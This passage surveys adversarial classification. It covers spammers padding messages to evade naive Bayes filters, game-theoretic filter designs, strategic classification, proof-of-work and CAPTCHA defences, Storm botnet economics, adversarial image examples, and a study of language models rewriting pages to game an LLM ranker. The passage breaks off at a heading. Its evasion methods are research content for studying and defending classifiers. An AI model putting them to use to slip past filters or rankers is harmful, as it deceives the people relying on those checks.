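The spammer then looks for the changes that bring the message's score below the threshold while taking the fewest points from his payoff. If every added word takes away the same number of points, he starts with the words that lower the score most. If the number varies, choosing the words is a form of the knapsack problem, and no known fast method always finds the best answer. The researchers rounded the word weights so that a program could build up the solution from smaller problems. The spammer makes the changes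 only if they take away fewer than the 20 points he stands to gain.

Finally, the filter recalculates how likely each message is to come from a spammer who behaves this way. If x′ is the message that arrives, then

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

where the sum runs over every original message x that the spammer would have turned into x′, including x′ itself if he would have left it alone. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, because the model assumes that honest senders change nothing.

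### A two-word example

Suppose a filter checks only for the words "free" and "meeting". "Free" occurs in 60% of spam and 6% of legitimate mail, and "meeting" in 2% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. The next table shows the results for 1,000 messages of each kind. The spammer can add "meeting" for 1 point, but he needs to keep "free" for his sales pitch.

| Words in the message | Legitimate | Spam as written | Odds of spam | Spam after the change | New odds |
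|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 752 | 392 | 0.5 | 392 | 0.5 |
| "Meeting" only | 188 | 8 | 0.04 | 8 | 0.04 |
| "Free" only | 48 | 588 | 12.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 1 | 600 | 50 |

The ordinary filter blocks only messages that contain "free" without "meeting", because only their odds of being spam are above 5.5. It catches 588 spam messages and wrongly blocks 48 legitimate ones. Once the spammer adds "meeting" to those 588 messages, the filter catches no spam and still blocks the 48 legitimate messages.

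The anticipating filter blocks messages that contain both words. It catches 600 spam messages and wrongly blocks only 12 legitimate ones, so the spammer's trick has made it more accurate. It delivers messages that contain "free" without the other word because it is designed on the assumption that no spammer will send them.

This last step is risky. A spammer who doesn't know the trick sends his advertisement unaltered, and the filter delivers it. A spammer who works out what the filter is doing can also stop adding "meeting", which saves him a point. The filter then has to return to its first rule, which forces the spammer back to his first trick.

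### What the experiments found

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections, one of which was the linguistics-list mail that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used, which contained 481 spam messages. A program played the spammer in three versions of the game. In one it could add up to 20 words, in another it could add up to 200 characters, and in the third it could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. These are the results on the linguistics mail with a penalty of 10.

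| Change to the spam | Naive Bayes: spam missed | Naive Bayes: legitimate blocked | Anticipating filter: spam missed | Anticipating filter: legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Words added | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Characters added | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms substituted | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes, while the anticipating filter missed about as many as naive Bayes had missed before the attack. The anticipating filter did worse when words were replaced with synonyms, probably because replacing a word removes evidence of spam. As in the two-word example, it also blocked fewer legitimate messages than naive Bayes. It let through legitimate messages that happened to look like undisguised spam, because it was designed on the assumption that real spam would be disguised.

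The test favoured the anticipating filter. The spammer believed he was facing ordinary naive Bayes, and the filter moved last, using an exact model of how he chose his words. The 93 missed messages therefore show how much perfect knowledge of an opponent helps, but they do not predict how the filter would do against real spammers.

The researchers also let the game continue for many rounds, with the spammer learning a new naive Bayes model of the filter each time. When he could only add words, the filter's results kept alternating between two values. The innocent words he added in one round became common in spam and stopped helping him, so he dropped them in the next. They then looked innocent again, and he went back to them.

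Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simplified game where each change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. In general, though, there are far too many strategies to search. With only ten words there are 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which Dalvi and colleagues considered highly unrealistic for spammers.

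### When neither side knows the other's costs

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows all the other's costs and payoffs, and that the spammer also knows the filter's word weights. They admitted that this was unlikely in practice but thought each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, so their attacker has to send test messages.

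*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), which analyses publishers who revise their pages to rank higher, makes the still-common assumption that they know the ranking function. This separates the effects of the ranking function from the effects of bad guesses about it, but real publishers usually have to guess.

A filter that doesn't know the spammer's costs and beliefs can still estimate what the spammer will probably do. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) represents these unknowns with probabilities. Its method draws many possible spammers at random, works out each one's best attack, and uses the share who choose a given attack as the probability of that attack.

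In the two-word example, suppose the filter's owner thinks that half of the spammers will add "meeting". Of the 588 spam messages with "free" alone, 294 arrive unaltered, which gives odds of 294/48 = 6.1. The other 294 join the 12 that already had both words, which gives odds of 306/12 = 25.5. Both are above 5.5, so the filter blocks every message that contains "free". It catches all 600 of these spam messages, whether or not the spammer adds "meeting", but also blocks 60 legitimate ones. The same rule is best for any estimate between about 10% and 55%, so a rough guess is enough.

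The extra 48 legitimate messages are lost because the filter's owner is uncertain about the spammer. The method also has no natural stopping point, because the spammer's best attack depends on what he thinks the owner expects him to do. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping when the owner has no further information to add.

Another approach is to learn from how people respond over repeated rounds. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) compares the learner's results with those of the best fixed rule, accounting for how people would have responded to that rule. This is a fairer standard than replaying old mail through a new filter, which assumes the spammer would have sent the same messages.

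### People who change their features

Spam filters face senders who want to do something the recipient dislikes, but many other classifiers judge people who simply want a good result, such as applicants to a school. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) modelled this second situation as a game between a Jury, who publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change his features at a cost. The Jury wants to judge contestants by their original features.

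The number of books in a household is highly correlated with children's success at school, but if a school used that number for admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

A school that knows what books cost can allow for this. In the model, a family's payoff is +1 if it is accepted and −1 if it is rejected, so it will spend up to 2 units to be accepted. If 25 books cost 1 unit, families will buy up to 50 books. A school that wants families who originally had more than 100 books should therefore require 150, because only those families will find it worthwhile to meet the requirement.

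The school now makes the right decisions, but a family with 110 books has to buy 40 more to get a place it already deserved. A defence against gaming can therefore shift costs onto people who never wanted to game the system.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a program can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when each state can be given a number and the cost of changing from one state to another is roughly the difference between their numbers. For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

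They also tested the method on 7,076 reviews and tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a web address or phone number, but loses little by changing the number of words. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were wrong. A program simulated the gaming, as in the work of Dalvi and colleagues, so the result does not show how Apontador's spammers would have responded.

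### Gaming and improvement

In the Jury's game, buying unread books and reading to one's children can look the same, because both may change the features without changing what the Jury was trying to measure. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) use cause and effect to distinguish gaming, which changes the prediction but not the underlying quality, from improvement, which changes both.

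Suppose a company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who respond by contributing more will become better programmers if contributing improves skill. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without improving their skill. Past data may show the same correlation in both cases, so the company cannot tell from the correlation alone which effect its rule will have.

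A proxy that has no effect on quality can still encourage improvement. Links do not make a page useful, but publishing a useful guide is one way to get them. If writing the guide costs less than buying the links, a site owner who cares only about his ranking will write the guide. Penalties for bought links can therefore make honest work the cheaper option as well as remove cheats from the results.

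A search company would need to know which properties of a page make it useful to design such incentives deliberately. Miller and colleagues proved that any general method for rewarding improvement must solve a difficult problem of cause and effect. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes using people's responses to identify the properties that matter. If page owners change a feature and their pages become no more useful, the feature was only a proxy for usefulness.

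### Three hard cases

If a search engine favours readable pages, an author may rewrite a page in clearer language only to rank higher. This is still improvement, because readers benefit whatever the author's motive. But if the engine uses readability as a proxy for accuracy, a clearer rewrite also raises the rank of a page of false medical advice without making it more accurate. The same edit can therefore be improvement or gaming, depending on which quality the ranking is meant to measure.

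Buying a recommendation looks like gaming, since the payment does not change the page being recommended. A seller's willingness to pay may reflect confidence in his goods, but it is evidence of quality only if bad sellers find it harder to pay than good ones. A dishonest seller with a high profit on each customer may be able to outbid an honest one. A paid link does some harm even when the recommender sincerely likes the product, because the search engine cannot distinguish it from an insincere one and has to give all such links less weight.

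The newsletter is the most awkward case. A filter wrongly blocks an issue that subscribers asked for, so the editor takes out "free" and "offer", and the next issue arrives. The edit changes the filter's prediction but not how much subscribers want the newsletter, so it is gaming by Miller and colleagues' definition. But it also corrects the filter's mistake, so the filter does better by Hardt and colleagues' measure, which scores the Jury on correct decisions. Dalvi and colleagues' game does not cover this case, because it assumes that honest senders never change their mail.

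It seems best to judge the newsletter by whether the new verdict is correct. The same goes for Peck's directory of repair shops, which used invisible keywords to reach a ranking it arguably deserved. The causal definition still helps predict what a rule will encourage, but it does not settle who has done something wrong. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people usually call a change good or bad from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues' argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule judges them, even when the system's owner calls this gaming.

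### What Goodhart's law leaves out

People often summarise these problems with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Hardt and colleagues word it as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure."

The law is a useful warning about tests such as Marchiori's reader ratings and the TrustRank experiment, which were run before anyone was trying to beat either method.

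But we cannot tell from the law which proxies will fail. The keywords tag lost its value much sooner than links did, because anyone could add false keywords freely, while getting a link from a respected site required money, deception or somebody's consent. More precisely, in the games of Dalvi and Hardt, a proxy holds up as long as the burden of faking it outweighs the benefit of a favourable classification.

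The law also doesn't predict how fast a proxy will fail. That depends partly on how quickly opponents can see the results of their attempts, which took much longer with search engines than with mail filters. It also depends on the cost of each attempt, which language models are reducing. *RLRF* (2025) proposes training language models on a ranking program's feedback so that they write pages that rank higher.

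The law also does not identify who is harmed. When search engines stopped relying on the keywords tag, those harmed included honest authors whose pages had few words to index.

### A simulation with a language model as the ranker

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, measured what happens when many authors adapt to a language model's ranking. They had one model rank web documents for 20 queries in each of six areas, including retail, news and debate. From 25 features, such as length, readability and number of citations, a simple classifier then identified the five that best distinguished the top 10% from the rest. In each of 20 rounds, a second model rewrote about 29% of the lower-ranked documents to make them more like the top 10%, with instructions to keep the facts. A third model judged quality.

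The researchers measured the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. For general web queries it dropped from 0.202 to 0.095, and for retail from 0.110 to 0.063. Average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail, so most of the rewriting was closer to gaming than to improvement, though it did little direct damage.

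To check that rewriting alone was not responsible, Gao and colleagues repeated the process in three areas with randomly chosen targets.

| Area | Change when copying the winners | Change with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The comparison supports their explanation, although in news about a third of the fall also occurred with random targets. The correlations were weak from the start, so resembling the winners was always a weak sign of quality. The correlations also stayed above zero in every area after 20 rounds, which fits a gradual loss better than the sudden failure that Goodhart's law seems to predict.

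The simulated authors had clearer information about the ranking than real ones would, and they did not plan ahead or respond to each other's plans. The ranking model never changed, whereas a search company would probably retrain or replace it during 20 rounds of rewriting. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how authors adapt to a ranking model, but not how a search company responds.

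## Making spam more expensive to send

A spammer will keep sending advertisements as long as they bring in more than they cost. The profit from a campaign is

profit = N × (r × m − c)

where N is the number of messages, r is the share of them that lead to a sale, m is what the spammer earns from each sale, and c is the cost of sending one message. Content filters lower r by keeping messages away from buyers. If r × m is still larger than c, though, the spammer can make up the loss by sending more. Other defences raise c or reduce m, and most of them do not depend on reading the text.

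### A small computation for every message

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring senders to spend computing time on each message. One of them had returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They wanted to deter junk mail without charging friends the price of a stamp to write to each other.

The sender's mail program combines the message, the time and the recipient's address, and reduces them to a fixed-length number x. It then has to compute y = f(x), where f is a "pricing function", which is moderately hard to compute but easy to check. The recipient's program computes x itself, checks y, and discards the message if y is wrong or the time is too far in the past. Because x depends on the address, a spammer cannot compute y once and send it to everyone. Doing a million computations of f together must also take almost as much work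 as doing them separately.

Their simplest pricing function requires the sender to find a number y whose square leaves a given remainder x when divided by a prime. With the small prime 23 and x = 13, one answer is y = 6, because 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding one takes roughly 1,000 by any known method for a prime of 1,024 binary digits, the size they suggested. Another function makes the sender guess until a guess works, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so adding 1 to k doubles the work.

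Dwork and Naor gave the example of a function that takes 10 seconds to compute and a hundredth of a second to check. The next table applies it to two senders, assuming computer time costs 5 cents an hour.

| Sender | Messages a day | Computing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 0.3 cents |
| Bulk mailer | 1,000,000 | 116 days | $139 |

The person would hardly notice, because the computer can do the work in the background. The bulk mailer would need 116 computers running all day. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) put the 2008 retail price of sending a million spam messages at under $80, so the computation would have more than doubled the cost.

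Requiring a computation for every message would also have hurt conference organisers and others who send wanted mail in bulk. Dwork and Naor therefore gave some of their functions a secret shortcut that makes the answer easy to compute. A central authority would hold the secret and process bulk mailings for a fee, which it could pass on to the recipients. Users could also list frequent correspondents, whose mail would need no computation. The list is easy to set up, but the shortcut requires every mail user to accept the same authority.

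### Computers that belong to someone else

The proposal assumes that spammers pay for the computers they use. By 2008 many were using botnets, networks of computers that criminals control through malicious software without the owners' knowledge. Kanich and colleagues studied a botnet called Storm, which assigned 347.6 million pharmacy advertisements to 31,348 of its computers over 26 days, or about 11,100 messages per computer.

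At 10 seconds a message, each computer would have needed 31 hours of processing spread over 26 days, and its owner would have paid for the electricity. To keep the computers busy for that whole period, the function would have had to take about 200 seconds per message. Someone who sent 20 messages a day would then have needed more than an hour of computing time each day.

The puzzle would still have slowed Storm down somewhat. Its computers stayed connected to the researchers' machines for only 40 minutes on average, and owners might have noticed that their computers were always busy. But any puzzle hard enough to stop a botnet would take too long to solve on an old laptop.

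### AltaVista's distorted letters

AltaVista faced a similar problem with its "Add-URL" form, which let anyone submit a web address for indexing. Promoters used programs to submit large numbers of addresses, some of them many times, to influence the rankings. *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (Baird and Popat, 2002) describes how Andrei Broder and his colleagues developed a test in 1997 that people could pass but programs could not.

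In the patent on the test, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, filed in April 1998, the server picks about eight random characters and draws each in a different typeface. It can stretch and rotate them, let them overlap, and place them on a confusing background such as a maze. The user has five minutes to type the characters. People who cannot see the picture can use a version with distorted speech.

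Digital Equipment, AltaVista's owner, had used a simpler test in 1996 for an online election poll. The poll displayed an American flag at a random place on the screen, and people had to click it before giving their opinion. This was meant to stop anyone from voting many times in quick succession.

In January 2002 Broder told Baird and Popat that the distorted-text test had been in use for "over a year" and had cut spam submissions by "over 95%". This is an inventor's spoken estimate without supporting counts, and it leaves unclear when the system went into regular use. It also does not measure how much web spam remained in AltaVista's index, since the crawler could still find pages by following links. A large fall in submissions is plausible, though the patent's stated goal was only to reduce automated submissions to "a manageable trickle", because people could still submit pages one at a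 time.

In 2000, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University named such tests CAPTCHAs, after Yahoo asked for help with programs that were joining its chat rooms to advertise. Baird and Popat judged that the gap between human and machine reading was wide and closing slowly. Three years later, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) reported in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* that computers had overtaken people at one part of the task. Computers still had more trouble separating characters that ran together, so designers could make the tests harder by crowding the letters. Spammers also paid people to solve CAPTCHAs, and this largely replaced the solving programs. A CAPTCHA solved this way works like Dwork and Naor's puzzle, except that the spammer pays for human labour.

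### Judging the sender instead of the message

A spammer can easily vary the wording of a message. Storm's software filled in templates from lists of words, so that every copy was different. It could not vary the sending computer's network address as easily, because the receiving server has to send replies to that address during delivery. A spammer usually needs another computer or network connection to get a new address.

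Mail servers can record how each IP address has behaved. The Composite Blocking List, a blacklist, contained 4 to 6 million addresses at any given time in 2008. It listed addresses that had sent mail to spamtraps, which are mailboxes set up to attract spam. A server can refuse mail from a listed address before it receives the text, so spammers cannot get past the block by changing their wording.

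These records can also harm innocent people. Fawcett recounts that in 2002 spammers found large numbers of unprotected mail servers in Korea and China, and some internet providers briefly blocked all mail from certain Asian countries. Several people can also share one address. Kanich and colleagues found 19 infected computers behind a single address at a North Carolina academic network, and blocking that address could have blocked everyone else who used it. An honest newcomer has no record, much like the new sites without incoming links that TrustRank could not distinguish from spam.

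Blacklists work on network addresses, but the "From" line of an email is only text, so a sender can write anyone's name there. Authentication lets the receiving server check it. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that anyone can check against a key published by the domain's owner. DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches the one verified by SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner state how receivers should handle messages that fail.

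Authentication identifies the domain responsible for a message but does not show whether its owner is honest. A spammer can register a domain and sign every message correctly. Authentication still makes it harder for spammers to exploit another domain's good reputation, because their messages count against their own domain.

Spammers responded by stealing identities as well as inventing them. According to Kanich and colleagues, blacklists led to the creation of large modern botnets, because spammers needed computers with clean records. Criminals also opened webmail accounts in bulk. Virus Bulletin's *Evading CAPTCHA* (2008) explains that Yahoo and Google signed their users' mail, so other servers were less likely to treat it as spam. The CAPTCHA on the sign-up page therefore helped protect those servers too, since any spammer who got past it could send mail under a trusted name.

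### The rules for bulk senders

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring large senders to authenticate their mail. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses has to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing mail, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com in May 2025, and Google tightened its enforcement that November.

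Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. This figure does not measure the change in spam. Some of the fall probably came from honest companies that set up authentication for the first time, and some spammers will have done the same.

The limit on complaints may matter more than authentication because it depends on how recipients react. Rewording a message helps only if fewer recipients complain. A spammer can still spread a mailing over many domains to keep each below 5,000 messages, but must then register and maintain them all.

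### How many messages make one sale

The effect of higher sending costs depends on how much spammers earn from each message. Kanich and colleagues measured this in spring 2008 by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers. Some of these computers, called "workers", sent the spam, and others relayed orders to them from the criminals' servers. The researchers ran eight of these relays and replaced the advertising links in the orders that passed through with links to their own harmless web sites.

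One site copied an online pharmacy that mainly advertised drugs such as Viagra. It let visitors fill a shopping cart but showed an error message when they tried to check out, so it never collected personal details. The other copied an electronic postcard site that Storm used to trick people into installing its software, but offered a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it. The researchers caused no additional spam, because Storm's workers would have received their orders through other go-betweens.

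| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempts to buy, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Addresses targeted for each of these | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

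About one in 376 visits to the pharmacy site led to an attempted purchase, while one in 12 visits to the postcard sites led to someone running the program. The researchers could not check whether the 28 buyers would have completed their orders. With so few purchases, the exact rate is uncertain, but only a large error would change the economics.

Suppose each buyer spent $100 and the spammer earned a 50% commission, the top of the range the researchers found for online pharmacies. The campaign would have brought in 28 × $50 = $1,400. At the retail price of $80 per million messages, sending it would have cost about $27,800. The spammer would have broken even at about $4 per million. The campaign would therefore have been profitable only for someone who could send spam for far less than the retail price, such as the botnet's operators.

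The study concluded that spammers were "economically susceptible to new defenses" (quoted in CircleID, 2008). This fits the calculation, since a small increase in sending costs or a small drop in sales could make such a campaign lose money. But the conclusion applies to one botnet and one product, and the prices are approximate.

### The case for content filters

*Spamalytics* also contains strong evidence that filters work. The researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists and checked which messages reached the inbox. In the pharmacy campaign, about one message in 15,000 got through at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter in the researchers' department, with somewhat lenient settings, let through one in 760. The researchers warned against using one short campaign to rank these services.

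If every provider had filtered spam as well as Gmail did, fewer than 24,000 pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox. The site received 10,522 visits, so people would have had to click on nearly half of those messages, which is hard to believe. Most of the visitors probably had weaker filters or none, or opened the messages in their junk folders. Spam could therefore remain worth sending even though the large providers blocked almost all of it.

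Returns from spam may have fallen far. In 2003 the Wall Street Journal investigated a spammer, Howard Carmack, whose sales rate of 0.00036 works out to 3,600 sales from ten million messages. Storm's pharmacy would have made about one sale from the same number. Filters may account for only part of the gap, because the products and mailing lists were different and Carmack's figure is an anecdote.

Filtering may have increased the amount of spam sent. Kanich and colleagues believed that filters had pushed spammers to send more, and one estimate put the total at more than 120 billion messages a day in 2008. In 2023 Google said that Gmail alone was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Filters can still be effective for users, to whom the amount of spam that arrives matters more than the amount sent, but mail providers have to pay for the computers that receive and reject the rest.

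### Where the money goes

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, using other organisations' feeds and infected computers they kept under observation. Programs visited the sites and grouped them by appearance. The researchers then identified the sellers of medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and made more than 100 purchases to learn which banks received the money.

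One of their examples shows how many businesses a single sale involved. On 27 October a botnet called Grum delivered an advertisement for Viagra. The link used a domain registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A computer in China directed visitors to a server in Brazil, which displayed Pharmacy Express, a shop belonging to a sales network based in Russia. The payment page was on a computer in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

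Defenders can attack any of these links, but most have cheap substitutes. The feeds contained 17.8 million different domain names, most of them from a single botnet. A spammer who loses one domain can redirect visitors through another, and some use thousands of infected computers to hide the server that hosts the shop. Kanich and colleagues found that 10% of visits came between a week and a month after the message, so closing sites does prevent some sales, but defenders have to keep doing it.

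Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the goods advertised in spam. To accept a credit card, a shop needs a bank to take payments on its behalf through a network such as Visa or MasterCard. These networks can fine or expel their member banks. A shop that loses its bank has to persuade another one to accept the risk, which takes much longer than registering a domain.

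This also explains why the sellers delivered the pills. A shop that took payment and sent nothing would face complaints and refunds through the card network, and could lose its bank, the one partner that was difficult to replace.

The researchers identified a bottleneck but did not test the effect of closing it. The card networks already had the power to act in 2010, and the researchers concluded that the networks were not applying enough pressure. Sellers might have found new banks or moved to forms of payment that were harder to block, though each change would probably have lost them some customers.

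Pressure on banks works only against spam that sells something by credit card. In "stock spam", the sender buys cheap shares, sends out messages praising them, and sells when the price rises, so the victims pay through ordinary stockbrokers. Two of the three Storm campaigns had no payment to block, because their postcards were meant only to infect more computers that could send spam.

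## Whether these episodes anticipated later adversarial machine learning

Many accounts of adversarial machine learning start with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The paper described photographs altered so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, yet a neural network that had recognised the originals labelled all the altered versions as ostriches. It called the altered images "adversarial examples". By then, spammers had already spent about ten years rewriting messages to fool learned filters.

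Calling spam a precedent could mean that the same mechanism was at work earlier, that later researchers built on the earlier work, or that experience with spam holds lessons for later systems. Each claim needs its own evidence, because two groups can discover the same mechanism independently, and a lesson can be sound even if nobody learned it from spam.

### Added words and altered pixels

The argument that spam and adversarial images share a mechanism has three premises:

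1. A program judges an item by features that the item's author can change.
2. The program's score depends on those features and only indirectly on the quality its makers care about.
3. The author can therefore change the score while keeping what matters to him, such as a sales pitch or the look of a photograph.

These premises describe a spam message padded with innocent words, and they also describe what Szegedy and colleagues did. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network f give that label:

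minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that, for every network and image tested, a small change to the image could make the network misclassify it. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. As with the words that spammers added, which changes were made mattered much more than how much was changed.

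Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that brings the two cases closer together. A linear classifier, like naive Bayes, adds up weighted features. If w is its list of weights and an attacker changes the input x by η, the score becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose an attacker can change each of an image's n pixel values by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, he moves every value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. This raises the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. An image might have 150,000 pixel values. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01 (an invented figure), the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5. If he chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.03.

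Spammers and image attackers both shift the same kind of weighted sum of input features, though a spammer can get past a filter with a few well-chosen words and an image attacker relies on many tiny changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues treated a deep network, which is nonlinear, as approximately linear near each image. They moved every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increased the network's error, and one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

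The linear explanation of adversarial examples is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where a network's response changes slope between an image and its altered version. If the linear explanation were right, both images should lie on the same straight segment of that response. They did not, and the response changed slope more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

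The arithmetic of spam therefore applies fully only to linear image classifiers, but these are about as easy to fool as deep networks. In the digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, the average change needed to cause errors was 0.062 for a simple linear classifier and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The three premises also hold for deep networks, even if they do not fully explain those networks' errors.

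### Programs that did not learn

Most of the systems that people gamed in the 1990s used rules or weights that their makers had chosen by hand. A trained network learns its weights from data, and its makers may not know which features it relies on until someone exploits them. This ignorance, which was absent in the case of keyword stuffing, is a large part of what makes adversarial examples a problem for machine learning in particular.

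One reply is that these attacks never depended on the target being a learned model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model go wrong. It points out that an attacker can also fool a hand-written classifier, or a person, as camouflage does, and it treats all of this as part of the broader pattern known as Goodhart's law.

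This reply admits the 1990s cases, but it makes the category too wide to be informative about machine learning, since it also includes soldiers in camouflage. Gilmer and colleagues also make an exception for poisoning, which requires a system that learns. The web spam of the 1990s seems better described as an early case of gaming a proxy, and the attacks on learned mail filters from about 2002 as early cases of evading machine learning. In 1997 Marchiori already treated bad search results as the work of an opponent, as later security researchers would, but the search engines he studied used formulas rather than machine learning.

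Researchers later applied machine learning to search ranking as well. In *Beyond PageRank* (2006), Richardson, Prakash and Brill of Microsoft trained a small neural network to score a page's general quality, regardless of the query. They had about 500,000 ratings by human judges of results for 28,000 queries. They gave the network pairs of pages and adjusted its weights whenever it scored the worse page too high. Its features included the words in links to the page, the number of visits by users of a Microsoft browser toolbar, and how often the page repeated its most common word. The network's ordering matched the judges' on 67.3% of new pairs, compared with 56.7% for PageRank and an expected 50% for guessing.

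Richardson and colleagues expected machine learning to make web spam harder. A spammer could target PageRank by getting more links, but to fool a ranker that used many features, they would have to fake several at once, perhaps without knowing what they were. If spammers ruined a feature, retraining would reduce its weight. Richardson and colleagues also hoped that a search engine could model spammers' moves in advance, and cited recent work on "adversarial classification", the name Dalvi and colleagues gave their game-theoretic model in 2004.

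The 67.3% figure measures agreement with human judges, so it can't show whether these hopes were justified. There was reason for caution, because Lowd and Meek had found the year before that the more accurate of their two mail filters was much easier to beat once an attacker could test words on it. But *Beyond PageRank* shows that by 2006, people at a search company saw web spam and attacks on learned classifiers as related problems.

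### Visible changes and invisible ones

A more serious difference between spam and adversarial images is the size of the changes. A message with 100 extra words looks different from the original, so nobody was surprised when a filter scored it differently. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues surprised researchers by showing that nearly invisible changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. Researchers had assumed that a network that recognises an image will also recognise anything almost identical to it. Szegedy and colleagues were studying what networks learn and had no attacker in mind.

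Spam could hardly have revealed this, because a sender either includes a word or leaves it out. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about malware in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*. Some detectors look at the commands that a program sends to the operating system, such as reading or writing a file, and these can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly darker. Malware authors also have to keep the program working, while any combination of pixel values is still a picture.

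Gilmer and colleagues argue that invisible changes matter less for security than they seem to. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make undetectable changes, but found no convincing example. They also sorted attackers by what each has to achieve.

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
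| Keep the content of a particular item | Streaming a copyrighted boxing match past a program that recognises it |
| Deliver some content in any form | Spam and malware |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Nothing beyond fooling the system | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Attackers often do not need their changes to an image to be invisible. People who watch a pirated boxing match do not mind if the picture is cropped. Researchers often motivated work on invisible changes with the example of a stop sign altered to deceive a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead. The makers of image spam did not have to preserve an existing picture at all.

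These examples imply that spammers are a more realistic model of a security attacker than someone who may change each pixel by 0.007, so the older research was closer to the real problem. But they also imply that much of the later research dealt with a different problem, which spam did not anticipate, where the attacker receives a random image and has to stay within a fixed distance of it. The criticism came partly from inside the field, since Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both early image papers and the 2018 critique.

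### 2004 or 2014

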